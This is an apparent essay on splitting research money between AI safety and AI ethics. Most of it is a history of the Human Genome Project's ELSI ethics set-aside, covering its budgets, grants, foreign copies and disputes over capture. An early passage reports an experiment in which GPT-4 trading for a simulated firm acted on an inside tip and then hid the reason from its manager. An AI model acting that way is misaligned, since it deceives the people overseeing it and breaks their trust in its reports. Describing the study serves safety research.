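# What past ethics research budgets teach about dividing money between AI safety and AI ethics

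## What is being divided, and why look to earlier science programmes?

Since 1988, several large science programmes have reserved part of their budgets for research on their own ethical and social effects. The best known example is the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) programme of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map human DNA that began in 1990. ELSI received 3 percent, and later 5 percent, of the project's budget.

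Funders of AI research now face a version of the same choice, but unlike in the genome project, two research fields want the money. AI safety research aims to prevent catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI, including human extinction. AI ethics research deals with problems caused by AI already in use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation and harm to users. People in the two fields often distrust each other, and they disagree about how to divide money, staff and computing power. Earlier science programmes show what happened when funders reserved money for ethics research, though they can't settle that disagreement.

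### The two fields

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the fields differ mostly in emphasis. Safety researchers worry about AI systems becoming capable enough to compete with humanity for control. Much of their work concerns alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

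The safety projects Häggström cites include a 2023 experiment in which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, trade shares for a simulated firm and gave it an inside tip. The model often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Häggström also cites OpenAI's programme for measuring dangerous capabilities, which in 2023 had persuasion as one of its four main categories. Persuasion is thought to matter for extinction risk because a system with no robots at its disposal could still act on the physical world by talking people into things.

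On the ethics side, the University of Amsterdam (2025) runs a laboratory on AI and health equity with a grant from the Dutch Research Council. Medical AI has shown bias by race, gender and income, and the laboratory works with developers and citizens on guidelines and methods for fairer systems. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House science office, describes a smaller project in *Field Theory* (2026). She, the journalist Julia Angwin and the technologist Rina Palta asked five widely used chatbots about US elections, and the chatbots routinely gave inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers.

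These examples are fairly typical of who does the work. AI companies do a good deal of safety research themselves, and philanthropy pays for much of the rest. The grantmaker then called the Open Philanthropy Project was an early funder. Ethics researchers more often work in universities, across philosophy, law, computer science and the social sciences, and rely on public research councils for funding. There are exceptions in both fields.

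### Why the labels cause trouble

Many writers call safety "long-term" and ethics "near-term". Häggström wants to drop both words. He notes that in 2020 the most ambitious forecast put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. An event that leading experts expect within the decade is not long-term in any ordinary sense.

The label "near-term" is also misleading. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the label can suggest that people who work on them are short-sighted. The paper also criticises the alternative labels, "ethics" and "safety". Concern for people in the far future is itself a position in moral philosophy, so "ethics" can't belong to one side. And if "safety" means only protection from extinction,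 it leaves out biased police software, even though that software can harm people.

Governments use the words differently again. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) has separate chapters on "ethical, legal, and societal implications" and "safety and security". This resembles the division at issue here, but the plan's summary of the safety chapter covers testing, verification and protection against cyberattack, and does not mention catastrophe. A government could therefore double a budget line marked "safety" without paying for any safety research in the sense used above.

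Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, offer the most useful repair. They argue that the two labels bundle together four separate questions about a piece of research:

- Capabilities: does it concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern effects on society now or far into the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
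- Extremity: does it consider effects of every size, or give priority to the very large ones?

Each is a matter of degree, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to another. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and whether data-hungry applications are already changing what people expect of privacy. Both questions concern the distant effects of present-day technology. They place most of their own work in this area because they think other researchers have neglected it. If one fund pays for research on current harms and another for research on advanced AI, the managers of each could tell an applicant with such a project that it belongs to the other.

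The bundling also leads people to talk past each other. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two really disagreed about how important and tractable it is to work on the problem today.

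Some research falls in both fields, most clearly research on chatbots that harm distressed users. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), a recorded conversation with the Oxford researcher Caroline Green, Nelson points out that the chatbots implicated in self-harm and suicide had probably passed some minimal safety testing before people used them for therapy and companionship. Research on these harms is ethics research because the victims are people using AI today. It may also be alignment research, because the fault may lie in a system doing something its developers never intended. Work on persuasion also belongs to both fields, since a model's ability to talk people into things is useful to a fraudster now and, according to safety researchers, to a rogue AI system later.

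The split between AI safety and AI ethics is more than a muddle over words. Bristow and colleagues, who call the two-camp picture a "false binary", still find real differences between the groups. Safety researchers think that uncontrollable AI agents will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers see almost no chance of them in the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to focus on the interests of the greatest number, including future people, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to the worst off. These differences bear directly on who should get the money. The two groups do agree on a good deal, including that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines how much they write papers together.

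### Three decisions

Disputes about funding AI safety and AI ethics usually conflate three decisions: how much money to reserve in total, whether to hold it in one budget or two, and who controls it.

Ethics researchers often complain that safety draws money and attention away from their field, which assumes that the total is fixed. Häggström describes an alternative using two neighbouring fields, A and B, that together make up a larger field, C. If C has a fixed pool of money, every gain for A is a loss for B. But attention to A might also persuade funders that C matters, in which case the pool grows and B may end up with more money. Which of these happens is an empirical question. People who believe the pool is fixed will fight over the split, while those who think it can grow may do better to ask for a larger total.

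People's views on whether AI safety and AI ethics should share a budget don't follow from their views about the labels. Bristow and colleagues reject the two-camp picture, yet their first recommendation is for institutions that give different concerns to different teams or departments. Someone could also think the fields are quite distinct and still want one committee to weigh their applications against each other.

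Control over which projects get funded is a separate issue. Some critics of safety research say that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful and draws regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance. If these critics are right, neither more money nor a second budget would help if the same companies chose the projects.

Three terms help keep these decisions apart. A set-aside, or earmark, is a share of a programme's budget that the programme may spend only on a named purpose. For example, the US genome institute's ELSI set-aside is at least 5 percent of its budget for grants to outside researchers and came to $23.53 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

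Fungibility is the degree to which reserved money replaces money that the funder would have spent on the same purpose anyway. If an agency that already spends $3 million a year on ethics research announces a $5 million set-aside and lets the old grants lapse, the field gains only $2 million. So we can learn little from the size of a set-aside until we know what the funder would have done without it.

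Capture happens when ethics or safety research comes to serve the interests of the main enterprise, meaning the science or technology whose effects the research should examine. It can happen through the research agenda, the people involved or the funding, even if nobody suppresses a finding. For example, a researcher who needs a second grant may learn which questions the scientists find helpful and favour those.

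### Who has already compared AI with genomics

The comparison dates back to at least 2016, when Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student in science policy, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson advised American research agencies to dedicate money to the ethical, policy and safety issues that AI raises. Their paper, *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, also warned the agencies against copying the genome project, saying that people widely regarded ELSI research "as not having affected either policy or ongoing technical research". Brundage and Bryson recommended building such research into technical projects as far as possible and earmarking funds to train students in ethics.

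They report the low opinion of ELSI without arguing for it, so it is evidence of little more than a reputation. Genomic medicine in the United States has its own version of the remedy, called "embedded ELSI", and Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues (2024) trace its origins in *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’*. The 2016 proposal is striking today for how little it separates the two fields. It lists "safely controlling advanced AI systems" and privacy in the same paragraph, as things the same public agencies should fund.

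Nelson is much more positive about the genome model. In September 2025 she published "An ELSI for AI" in *Science*. Brigitte Nerlich, in Making Science Public's *Participation at the core*, summarises the article's four principles as the integration of ethical research, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence-gathering. According to Nerlich, Nelson treats community engagement as central to the scheme rather than a late addition.

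Nelson cites the response to a Chinese researcher who edited the genomes of human embryos as evidence that ELSI worked. The case became public in 2018. Nelson concedes in the Nelson and Green conversation that ELSI did not prevent the experiment, but so many discussions had already taken place that the international community could condemn it almost at once. By contrast, when a young person dies after long exchanges with a chatbot, people still argue over whether the chatbot, the child or someone else is to blame.

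This success is more modest than it may sound, because scientists and officials had also debated gene editing in many places outside ELSI grants, and it is hard to say how much of the quick agreement to credit to the programme. Still, Nelson's claim and Brundage and Bryson's verdict can both be true, since she is talking about a shared sense of what is out of bounds, while they were asking about policy and laboratory practice. Whether ELSI succeeded depends a good deal on which of these a funder meant to pay for.

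Lilian Coral, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, models her proposal on the entire Human Genome Project, including its ethics budget. She wants Congress to fund an international public AI effort, including an open language model for civic use, and to tie ethics money to it as it did with the genome project.

The Netherlands has already applied the genome approach to AI. European programmes adopted that approach in 1994 under the name ELSA, with "aspects" replacing "implications". Leiden University (2022) announced that the Dutch national research council had given more than €10 million to five ELSA laboratories, about €2.1 million each. The plan has since grown to thirty laboratories. Ryan and Blok (2025), in *What's Economics Got to Do with It?*, put each at €2.2 million over five years with some twenty researchers, which would make roughly €66 million and 600 people in total. The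 Amsterdam laboratory on health equity is one of the ELSA laboratories. Ryan and Blok list defence, farming, poverty, media and health among the subjects, but not catastrophic risk.

### Where the comparison is weak

The most serious difference is who pays for the main enterprise. Public agencies led the genome project, so Congress could reach a large part of the field by attaching a condition to public money, although a private company, Celera, ran its own sequencing effort. Private companies lead AI, and a 5 percent rule on government AI programmes would leave their own spending untouched. Nelson observes that genome research was less commercial and that its leaders felt a duty to explain themselves to the public. She doubts that the United States will legislate to make AI companies do the same, so she appeals to their reputations instead. That may persuade some of them, but a company can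 withdraw a voluntary commitment far more easily than an agency can ignore Congress. Coral's plan avoids this problem by creating a public AI project to which the old rule could apply, but that is a much larger undertaking than an ethics budget.

The ELSA tradition also has little experience with commerce. Ryan and Blok searched its literature for any treatment of economics and found sixteen usable papers, ten of which did not mention the subject. They suggest that one reason is that many of the papers focus on publicly funded genomics. The sample is small, but one would expect work on publicly funded research to say little about commerce.

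Fungibility is also a bigger problem in AI, at least on the safety side. Sequencing machines worked without ethicists, but a company needs some alignment research to sell an AI model at all, because customers won't pay for one that ignores their instructions. Some of what the company reports as safety spending is therefore money it would have spent anyway, and outsiders will struggle to tell how much.

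Timing also differs. The genome project had an end point, and its ethics programme started alongside it. AI has no agreed end point and, as Coral admits, much of the technology has already been released. Nerlich adds that AI is developing quickly and that it is difficult to involve the public in decisions that engineers make in mathematical form.

Finally, ELSI never divided catastrophic risks from everyday ones. *Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025* (Greenbaum, 2026) lists its early questions as genetic testing, privacy, discrimination, informed consent and the potential for eugenic misuse. The last concerned the future of whole populations, but it belonged to the same programme as the wording of consent forms. We can therefore learn a fair amount from the genome programme about how much money to reserve and who should control it, but little about whether to keep one budget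 or two, because it never had to choose. Nanotechnology is a closer precedent for that question, since physical hazards and social questions had separate budget lines.

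## How did the Human Genome Project's ethics budget work?

In October 1988, James Watson, the first head of the genome project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told a press conference that the project would spend part of its money on studying its own effects on society. In *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996), Eric Juengst, a bioethicist who ran the NIH's Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) branch in its first years, writes that Watson set aside 3 to 5 percent on his own authority, in answer to a reporter's question. Juengst suggests that the anonymous reporter may deserve the most credit for the ethics budget.

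Juengst writes that the announcement surprised the congressional subcommittee that funds the NIH as much as it surprised biologists, though many people believe that Congress forced the budget on the scientists. Two official feasibility studies had warned of discrimination based on genetic tests and of the commercialisation of genetics, but no one had proposed that the project itself pay for research on these problems.

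Watson's motives are still in dispute. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who directed the ELSI programme from the 1990s, report years of speculation about whether he was worried about harm or wanted to protect the project's funding. They note that the project needed billions of dollars from Congress and would have had to address the concerns somehow to get the money. He may well have had both reasons.

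### From a remark to a law

*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how the NIH set up a working group on ethics in January 1989 and published its first call for proposals that March. The call was very open, and in effect the NIH was asking outside researchers what the field should be about. It asked what concerns genome research raised for society and for individuals, which questions in ethics and law needed attention, what precedents could teach, what the policy options were, and how to inform and involve the public.

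The US Department of Energy, the NIH's partner in the genome project, wanted better ways to measure the biological effects of radiation. It had no ethics budget. At a subcommittee hearing in 1989, Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, told one of its officials that setting money aside would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously or not". Gore wanted a financial commitment comparable to the NIH's, but not a copy of its programme. The department, which Juengst describes as "embarrassed into" contributing, agreed to set aside 3 percent of its genome research funding.

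Under the first five-year plan, the ethics share at the NIH was to rise from 3 to 5 percent over three years, and Dolan and colleagues date the increase to 1991. Some people inside the agency still thought the idea was a mistake. At a 1990 briefing for the directors of the NIH institutes, Watson defended it by saying the cat was already out of the bag. A senior official replied, "But why inflate the cat? Why put the cat on TV?"

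Until 1993 the budget depended on Watson's promise and the agencies' own plan, so a later director could have dropped it. The NIH Revitalization Act, passed that June, removed most of that discretion. The law, now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, requires the institute's director to make available "not less than 5 percent" of certain appropriations for proposals on the ethical and legal issues associated with the genome project, including patents. That clause does not mention "social" issues, although the programme has always included social research.

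The 5 percent is a minimum, so a director may spend more. The minimum lapses for a year if the director certifies to two congressional committees that too few proposals on ethical issues meet the legal requirements for funding. This exception keeps the institute from having to fund bad research to meet the minimum. It could also tempt a hostile director to judge proposals very strictly, though certifying the shortage to Congress would make that decision visible.

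Nobody seems to have calculated how much ethics research the genome project needed, so genomics' use of 5 percent is a very weak reason to propose the same share for AI.

### How the money reached researchers

The programme spends its money mainly through extramural grants, which a government agency gives to outside researchers, usually after peer review. The institute publishes a call, university researchers send in proposals, and a panel of other researchers scores them. Some NIH institutes have used a payline, a cut-off score that largely decides which proposals get money, but the genome institute has long had none. Hutter (2026) explains in *Inside Extramural* that the institute weighs scores alongside its own priorities, the applicant's career stage and the balance of its portfolio. Reviewers have a good deal of influence over which ELSI projects go ahead, but the institute that funds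 the genome science makes the final choice.

In 1990 a revised call named nine topics:

- fairness in insurance, employment, criminal justice, education and other areas
- how individuals and society react to genetic information
- privacy and confidentiality, including ownership and consent
- genetic counselling and the testing of individuals and populations
- reproductive decisions
- the introduction of genetics into ordinary medical practice
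- past misuses of genetics, especially eugenics
- commercialisation, including patents and access to data
- philosophical questions, such as what counts as health and whether genes determine behaviour

The Department of Energy ran a smaller grant programme focused on privacy, the fair use of genetic information and public education. In 2000 the programme still had only one staff member.

Researchers choose most of the topics themselves. In 2023, they proposed research projects that received $13.8 million and training grants that received $2.6 million, together 71 percent of the total, according to *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, a guide from the National Human Genome Research Institute. The institute chose the subject or form of another $5 million of work, including its research centres and a biennial congress. Ethics research embedded in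 larger genomics projects received only $0.7 million.

When the institute wanted work on a particular problem, it issued a targeted call and then brought the winners together. It first did this in 1991 for cystic fibrosis, where laboratories could already identify healthy carriers. The programme funded seven studies of carrier screening and had the investigators meet regularly as a consortium, partly to avoid duplicating work. Boyer and McEwen write that this became the model for many later calls. From 2004 the programme also paid for Centers of Excellence, which were larger teams of ethicists, social scientists and geneticists, and by 2019 it had funded more than eleven.

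The grant system also influenced the kind of research it funded. In 2000 an advisory group reviewed the portfolio and found very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological or economic analyses. It suspected that the R01, the standard NIH research grant, was partly responsible. This is plausible, because an R01 application needs preliminary data, which a psychologist surveying patients can provide more easily than a philosopher working on the concept of disease. An AI ethics budget could have the same problem if it is run through an agency whose forms were made for laboratory science.

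The original design included a joint working group as well as grants. The two agencies announced the group in November 1990 to guide both grant programmes, organise conferences and coordinate work on policy options. Its first chair was Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist, and its members included experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine. It set up task forces on privacy and insurance. The agencies paid for the group out of their administrative budgets, not the grant money. At a workshop in January 1991, the programme settled on four policy priorities: when to introduce new genetic tests into medicine, how to keep genetic information confidential, how to prevent discrimination by employers and insurers, and how the project might change ideas of disease and normality.

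By September 1991 the NIH had funded twenty-five ELSI grants and ten national conferences. Shaping policy was harder than funding research. Boyer and McEwen say that the agencies never clearly divided responsibility between the working group and the grant programme. The working group was part of the agencies' advisory structure and had little influence over national policy, while the grant programme could pay for research on a problem but had no authority to act on the results. The working group no longer existed by 1997, after a dispute over its independence, but the grant programme continued.

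### How much money, and 5 percent of what?

The set-aside grew about fifteenfold between 1990 and 2023, not adjusted for inflation. Benowitz (2014), in *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment*, puts the total by 2014 at nearly $317 million for more than 480 projects, an average of about $660,000 each. The table gives figures by US government fiscal year, which ends on 30 September.

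| Fiscal year | ELSI money | Institute's budget for outside research | ELSI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.57 million | – | – | NHGRI |
| To end of 1999, NIH total | over $58 million | – | – | Dolan and colleagues |
| To end of 1999, Energy total | $18.2 million | – | – | Dolan and colleagues |
| 2013 | $18 million | – | – | Benowitz |
| 2018 | $21 million | $391 million | 5.37% | Dolan and colleagues |
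| 2019 | $21 million | $405 million | 5.19% | Dolan and colleagues |
| 2020 | $22 million | $430 million | 5.12% | Dolan and colleagues |
| 2021 | $23 million | $437 million | 5.26% | Dolan and colleagues |
| 2023 | $23.53 million | about $471 million (implied) | 5% | NHGRI |

From 2018 to 2021, the institute kept its ethics spending close to the legal minimum, never exceeding it by as much as half a percentage point.

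The percentages in the table apply only to money for outside research, not to what the institute spends on its own laboratories, staff and offices. Congress gave the institute $663.2 million for 2026, and five percent of that would be $33.2 million. If the institute spends about as much on outside research as it did in 2023, the set-aside for ELSI research will be $23.5 million, which is 3.5 percent of the whole budget and nearly $10 million less than five percent of it.

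The law seems to set a wider base. The 5 percent comes from the amounts appropriated for several of the institute's purposes, which include planning research, training, international coordination and telling the public about advances in genomics, as well as funding proposals. Official descriptions also vary. Benowitz, writing for the institute, describes 5 percent of the NIH genome project's budget, while the institute's later guide refers to 5 percent of its extramural programme. There may be a good legal reason for using the narrower base. But a rule for AI would need to define its base much more clearly, because "5 percent of AI spending" could mean 5 percent of a company's research budget, its payroll or the cost of its data centres, which differ enormously.

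Dolan and colleagues write that before the programme began there was almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies, apart from some narrow technology assessments and sociological studies. If so, the set-aside was mostly new money, because there was little existing spending for it to replace. But when participants at the 1991 workshop discussed whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology, the geneticist Eric Lander said it was "much more likely to distort research in bioethics". He was probably right that some scholars would move to the newly funded topics, so the budget could increase research on the ethics of genetics while drawing people away from other problems in medical ethics.

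### Copies in other countries

Other governments soon set up similar programmes. The table follows Dolan and colleagues' list, and a dash means they give no percentage.

| Country | Programme | Share reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Medical, ethical, legal and social research within the national genome programme, 1992–1997 | – |
| Canada | GE3LS at Genome Canada, since 2000 | – |
| Netherlands | National genomics funding, 2001 | 4% |
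| Netherlands | Netherlands Genomics Initiative, 2004 | 5% |
| Norway | Research Council's ELSA programmes, 2002–2014 | – |
| Norway | BIOTEK2021 and NANO2021, for biotechnology and nanotechnology | 2–5% |
| South Korea | Government ELSI programme, 2001 | – |
| Austria, Finland and Germany | ELSAGEN, a joint programme, 2009 | – |

The Dutch government's 4 percent of its €189 million for genomics came to about €7.6 million. Three years later, the Netherlands Genomics Initiative divided its 5 percent between projects that researchers proposed and a new Centre for Society and Genomics, which housed about fifty projects. Canada's GE3LS covers economic and environmental questions as well as ethical, legal and social ones. Genome Canada, the non-profit corporation that runs it, gets only part of its money from the federal government. Britain paid for its centres separately, through its social science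 research council.

All the known shares are between 2 and 5 percent. This is weak evidence that 5 percent is about right, because the people planning the later programmes already knew the American figure. It does show that governments found shares of this size politically acceptable and were willing to use them outside genomics.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The 5 percent rule is still in force, but the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which applies it, has changed leaders several times since March 2025. Eric Green, its director for more than fifteen years, left on 17 March 2025 when his term ended without renewal (Fierce Biotech, *Director of National Human Genome Research Institute departs*, 2025). Officials put his successor, Vence Bonham, on administrative leave after two weeks in the role (Fierce Biotech, *new leader of NIH's genome research institute put on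 administrative leave*). Carolyn Hutter later served as acting director. By September 2026, Judy Cho was director and Hutter was her deputy (programme for NHGRI's *109th Meeting of the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research*, 2026).

Scientific American reported that communications, computing and administrative staff across the NIH received termination notices on 1 April 2025. The ELSI programme's outside advisers wrote in NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) that the institute could no longer update its website and did not know whether it would keep one. They suggested reaching researchers through professional societies' mailing lists and informal office hours. They also thought it "imperative" for the institute to tell people that it still valued ELSI research and that funding was still available. The loss of communications staff matters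 because fewer researchers will apply if they think the budget has gone, and under the 1993 law a shortage of acceptable proposals is the only ground for suspending the minimum.

The cuts also reached the institute's History of Genomics Program. In Contingent Magazine's *The Losses*, its head archivist describes a repository of about half a million pages of digitised documents, along with other material from the genome project. The loss of the programme is badly timed, because people in AI policy are looking to that project for lessons.

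Congress has so far protected the money. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NIH's $47.4 billion budget by about 40 percent and reorganising the agency, according to Science's *NIH Under Siege* (2025). *Director's Update* (Hutter, 2026), a presentation to the genome institute's advisory council, lists $27.9 billion for the NIH in that proposal and no separate amount for the institute. Congress instead approved $47.5 billion for the NIH and $663.2 million for the institute. For 2027 the president has requested $41 billion for the NIH and $620 million for the institute.

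The 2027 request would cut the institute's budget by 6.5 percent. If spending on outside research fell in proportion, the ELSI minimum would drop from about $23.5 million to $22 million without anyone deciding to spend less on ethics. A reorganisation could do more damage, because the law applies the 5 percent to money appropriated for this institute. If Congress merged the institute into a larger body, it would probably need to rewrite the rule to keep it.

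Steady totals can also hide disruptions, as Kim (2026) points out for the NIH as a whole in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*. In *Written Testimony* to the House oversight committee, Ginexi (2026) counts at least 5,468 grants that the NIH had terminated or suspended by April 2026, with over $450 million still lost despite court orders to restore grants. The count covers every field, so it doesn't show how many ELSI projects stopped. However, the cancellations disproportionately affected research into health disparities, which many ELSI researchers study. The ELSI programme's advisers reported that universities were interpreting the new rules on such research very differently because they had no clear guidance.

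The institute used to release most grants year by year. Hutter says that it now increasingly commits the whole amount at the start, partly because it has fewer staff to manage grants, and that in 2026 it is doing this for every award to an early-stage investigator. A four-year project costing $400,000 a year used to take $400,000 out of the first year's ELSI budget, but when funded upfront it takes $1.6 million. During this transition, the institute can spend its full 5 percent and still start far fewer projects.

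The main ELSI calls expired in November 2026. The institute had proposed a successor in May, even as it was closing other targeted calls, and Govly's *NIH Solicitation for Research on Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications of Genomics* (2026) lists a June forecast of the new call. NHGRI staff describe the changes as minor and meant to make the language simpler and clearer in *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026). That description is mostly fair, since the proposal still covers four broad areas, accepts legal and philosophical work, and encourages researchers to involve communities.

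Some of the emphasis has shifted, though. In the previous proposal, NHGRI's *Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2023), staff wanted applicants with a wider range of "lived experiences" and allowed extra time and money for community-led projects. In the 2026 version, staff left out both points and asked for "rigorous and replicable approaches that yield objective findings". They also renamed the research area "Genomics and sociocultural structures and values" as "Norms, values, and beliefs about genomics". These are short planning documents, and the differences may have little effect on which projects win funding. But the institute could make all these changes without changing the 5 percent share, because the law leaves the choice of research questions almost entirely to the people who run the programme.

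## Did the genome project capture its own ethics programme?

Critics of the genome project suspected from the start that it was buying off the people most likely to oppose it. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a campaign group that grew out of the 1970s debate over splicing DNA between species, worked on the same issues as the ELSI programme. But it announced that it would not ask the NIH for money, because it wanted to keep its views independent.

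The genome institute could have captured the programme through its people, its agenda or its money. There is good evidence that it controlled its advisers, some evidence that it kept awkward questions out of the research, and very little evidence that individual researchers kept quiet for fear of losing their grants.

The most damning evidence is a remark attributed to Watson. According to Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's working group, Watson told a genetics policy meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She says he also wanted the group to get things wrong if it did act, and that his ideal chair was Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star. Dolan and colleagues repeat the remark but attribute it to Andrews, who had resigned from the group in protest. Even if she quoted Watson exactly, he may have been joking.

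Watson's conduct doesn't fit the remark very well. Hanna (1995), in a background paper for the Institute of Medicine, reports that Watson pressed for Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist sceptical of the genome project, to join the working group. Watson also suggested that ELSI's share of the budget could rise to 10 percent by 1996. Someone who wanted the group to fail had little reason to do either. He had also left before the worst of the trouble, so his motives matter less than the powers his successor inherited.

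### The research agenda

When Watson argued for ELSI, he took for granted that genome research was worth doing. In Juengst's account, the programme was meant to show conscientious genome scientists how to do valuable work in a socially responsible way. That purpose covers questions about privacy and discrimination, but not whether the public would gain more if Congress spent the money on something else.

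George Annas and Sherman Elias, who held early ELSI grants, wrote that at the 1991 workshop on policy priorities, perhaps the most important question of all, whether the project should go ahead at that time, received no priority rating. They weren't surprised, because they thought a project was the wrong funder for independent research on whether it deserved its money. Few people would trust a grantee who found that the project should continue, and one who found that it should stop would be asking the funder to close itself down.

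Juengst accepts this limit, but he thinks grantees could still have hurt the project. It needed money from Congress every year, and he argues that enough scholars making a politically persuasive case against it could have stopped it. His example is a federal network of genetic services that gradually lost its funding after its mass screening programmes in the 1970s got bad press. This shows that bad press can end a genetics programme, but not that researchers will produce bad press while the programme is paying them.

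Nobody could reasonably expect the genome project to fund a fair inquiry into whether it should exist, so the absence of that question is a limit of the design and poor evidence of capture. The neglect of commerce is harder to excuse. The working group's first priorities were the privacy of genetic information, the safety of new tests and the fair use of results. Hanna notes that it left out patents, commercial influence on research and genome scientists' conflicts of interest. One member, Robert Cook-Deegan, explained that the group had assumed other staff at the institute were dealing with commercial issues.

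Hanna found only one grant that directly concerned the project's effects on science itself: $100,000 in 1992 for a study of ties between universities and industry in genetics. The ethics programme had barely studied gene patents or the financial interests of genome officials when disputes over them brought its founder, Watson, into conflict with the director of the NIH and contributed to Watson's resignation.

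The gap was still there in 2000, when the programme's advisers reviewed its grants. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group's *A Review and Analysis of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications* (2000) found that researchers had largely overlooked how commercial interests affected genomics and the development of genetic tests. They had done few studies of behavioural genetics, genetic enhancement or unequal access to genetic services, and had avoided broad questions of fairness. For example, hardly anyone with an ELSI grant had asked whether it would be right for the law to protect people whose genes predispose them to illness better than people who are likely to become ill because they were born poor.

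The advisers blamed targeted calls for research on cystic fibrosis and cancer testing, not capture. They thought the calls had attracted so many good applications that the whole portfolio skewed towards narrow clinical questions. They also blamed the NIH's standard application form. The form may explain the shortage of philosophy, but it explains the neglect of commerce less well. Researchers can survey scientists about their company ties with much the same methods they use to survey patients about their test results, so the form shouldn't have been much of an obstacle.

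Even if the targeted calls are to blame, the institute is still partly responsible, because it chose their subjects. Dolan and colleagues, who have drawn salary support from the ELSI programme, point out that its strategic plans aim to bring genomics into medicine. That requires thousands of research volunteers and patients who accept the technology. They suggest that studies with no bearing on this goal may have had a lower priority, but they don't claim to have shown this.

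Juengst, who headed the ELSI branch until 1994, supplies more direct evidence, though most of his essay defends the programme. He writes that after Francis Collins succeeded Watson in 1993, studies of the genome project's history, philosophical assumptions and culture needed "increasingly prolonged" defence by staff to win funding, even after passing peer review.

Juengst links the change to Collins's preference for practical results. Collins had worked on the search for a breast cancer gene and felt responsible for women who might face discrimination because of it. That is a respectable reason to favour practical work. But the studies that now needed extra justification were also those most likely to examine the genome project itself, so the preference could have protected the project from criticism without anyone intending it.

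### The advisers and the dispute of 1996

The working group was in a weak position from the beginning. Hanna explains that its members, apart from the chair, were technical consultants whom the institute's director could dismiss at will. Federal rules treated working groups as temporary, and Juengst notes that under the law on advisory committees, this one did not exist between meetings.

The programme's insurance task force did call for universal access to basic health services, and the programme issued a public statement about companies' efforts to sell tests for breast cancer risk. Some genome scientists thought this was none of the project's business. One, who was lobbying for more scientists to join the group, complained that if it wanted to reform health care, Hillary Clinton should pay for it, since she led the White House's work on the subject. But as Juengst observes, these initiatives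 all dealt with the genome project's downstream effects. The group was willing to challenge insurers, employers and testing companies, but it left the project itself largely alone.

In December 1993 Collins argued that the group should become a proper policymaking body. He paid for two staff posts out of the budget for his own new laboratories, and the group gained clinicians, lay representatives and genome scientists. The extra staff let the group do more but made it more dependent on the institute. The institute then set up its own policy office in 1995 and a bioethics office in 1996, whose employees did some of the same work as the group.

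Andrews became chair in 1995. Early in 1996, Collins vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned that February, complaining that the institute was interfering with the group's budget and position statements. She later wrote that Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a voting member, a genome scientist whom the group had neither nominated nor voted for.

Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to have some limits "because it is not a free-standing commission". He was right about the group's legal status, which was a large part of the problem.

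Troy Duster, a sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be independent of the institute. Genetics was producing tests much faster than treatments, and Duster called the growing gap a time bomb. He thought it "particularly absurd" to spend 95 percent of the money on mapping and sequencing and 5 percent on the social consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?"

By 1993 the NIH ethics programme had paid out just over $10 million in total, and Juengst notes that a single genome researcher, Eric Lander, received as much in that year alone. But a bigger share would not have resolved the argument between Andrews and Collins, because the same director could still have vetoed the anthology even with a 50:50 split. Of Duster's two proposals, only independence addressed that dispute.

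On 30 April 1996 Collins and Ari Patrinos, who oversaw the Department of Energy's part of the genome project, appointed a committee to evaluate the group. Andrews thought it might be an investigation into her resignation. Collins's role in choosing the evaluators was awkward, since his own conduct was part of the dispute. Still, the eleven members included Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist who had studied how the genome project set its priorities, and the committee conducted its interviews and wrote its report without the institute's staff.

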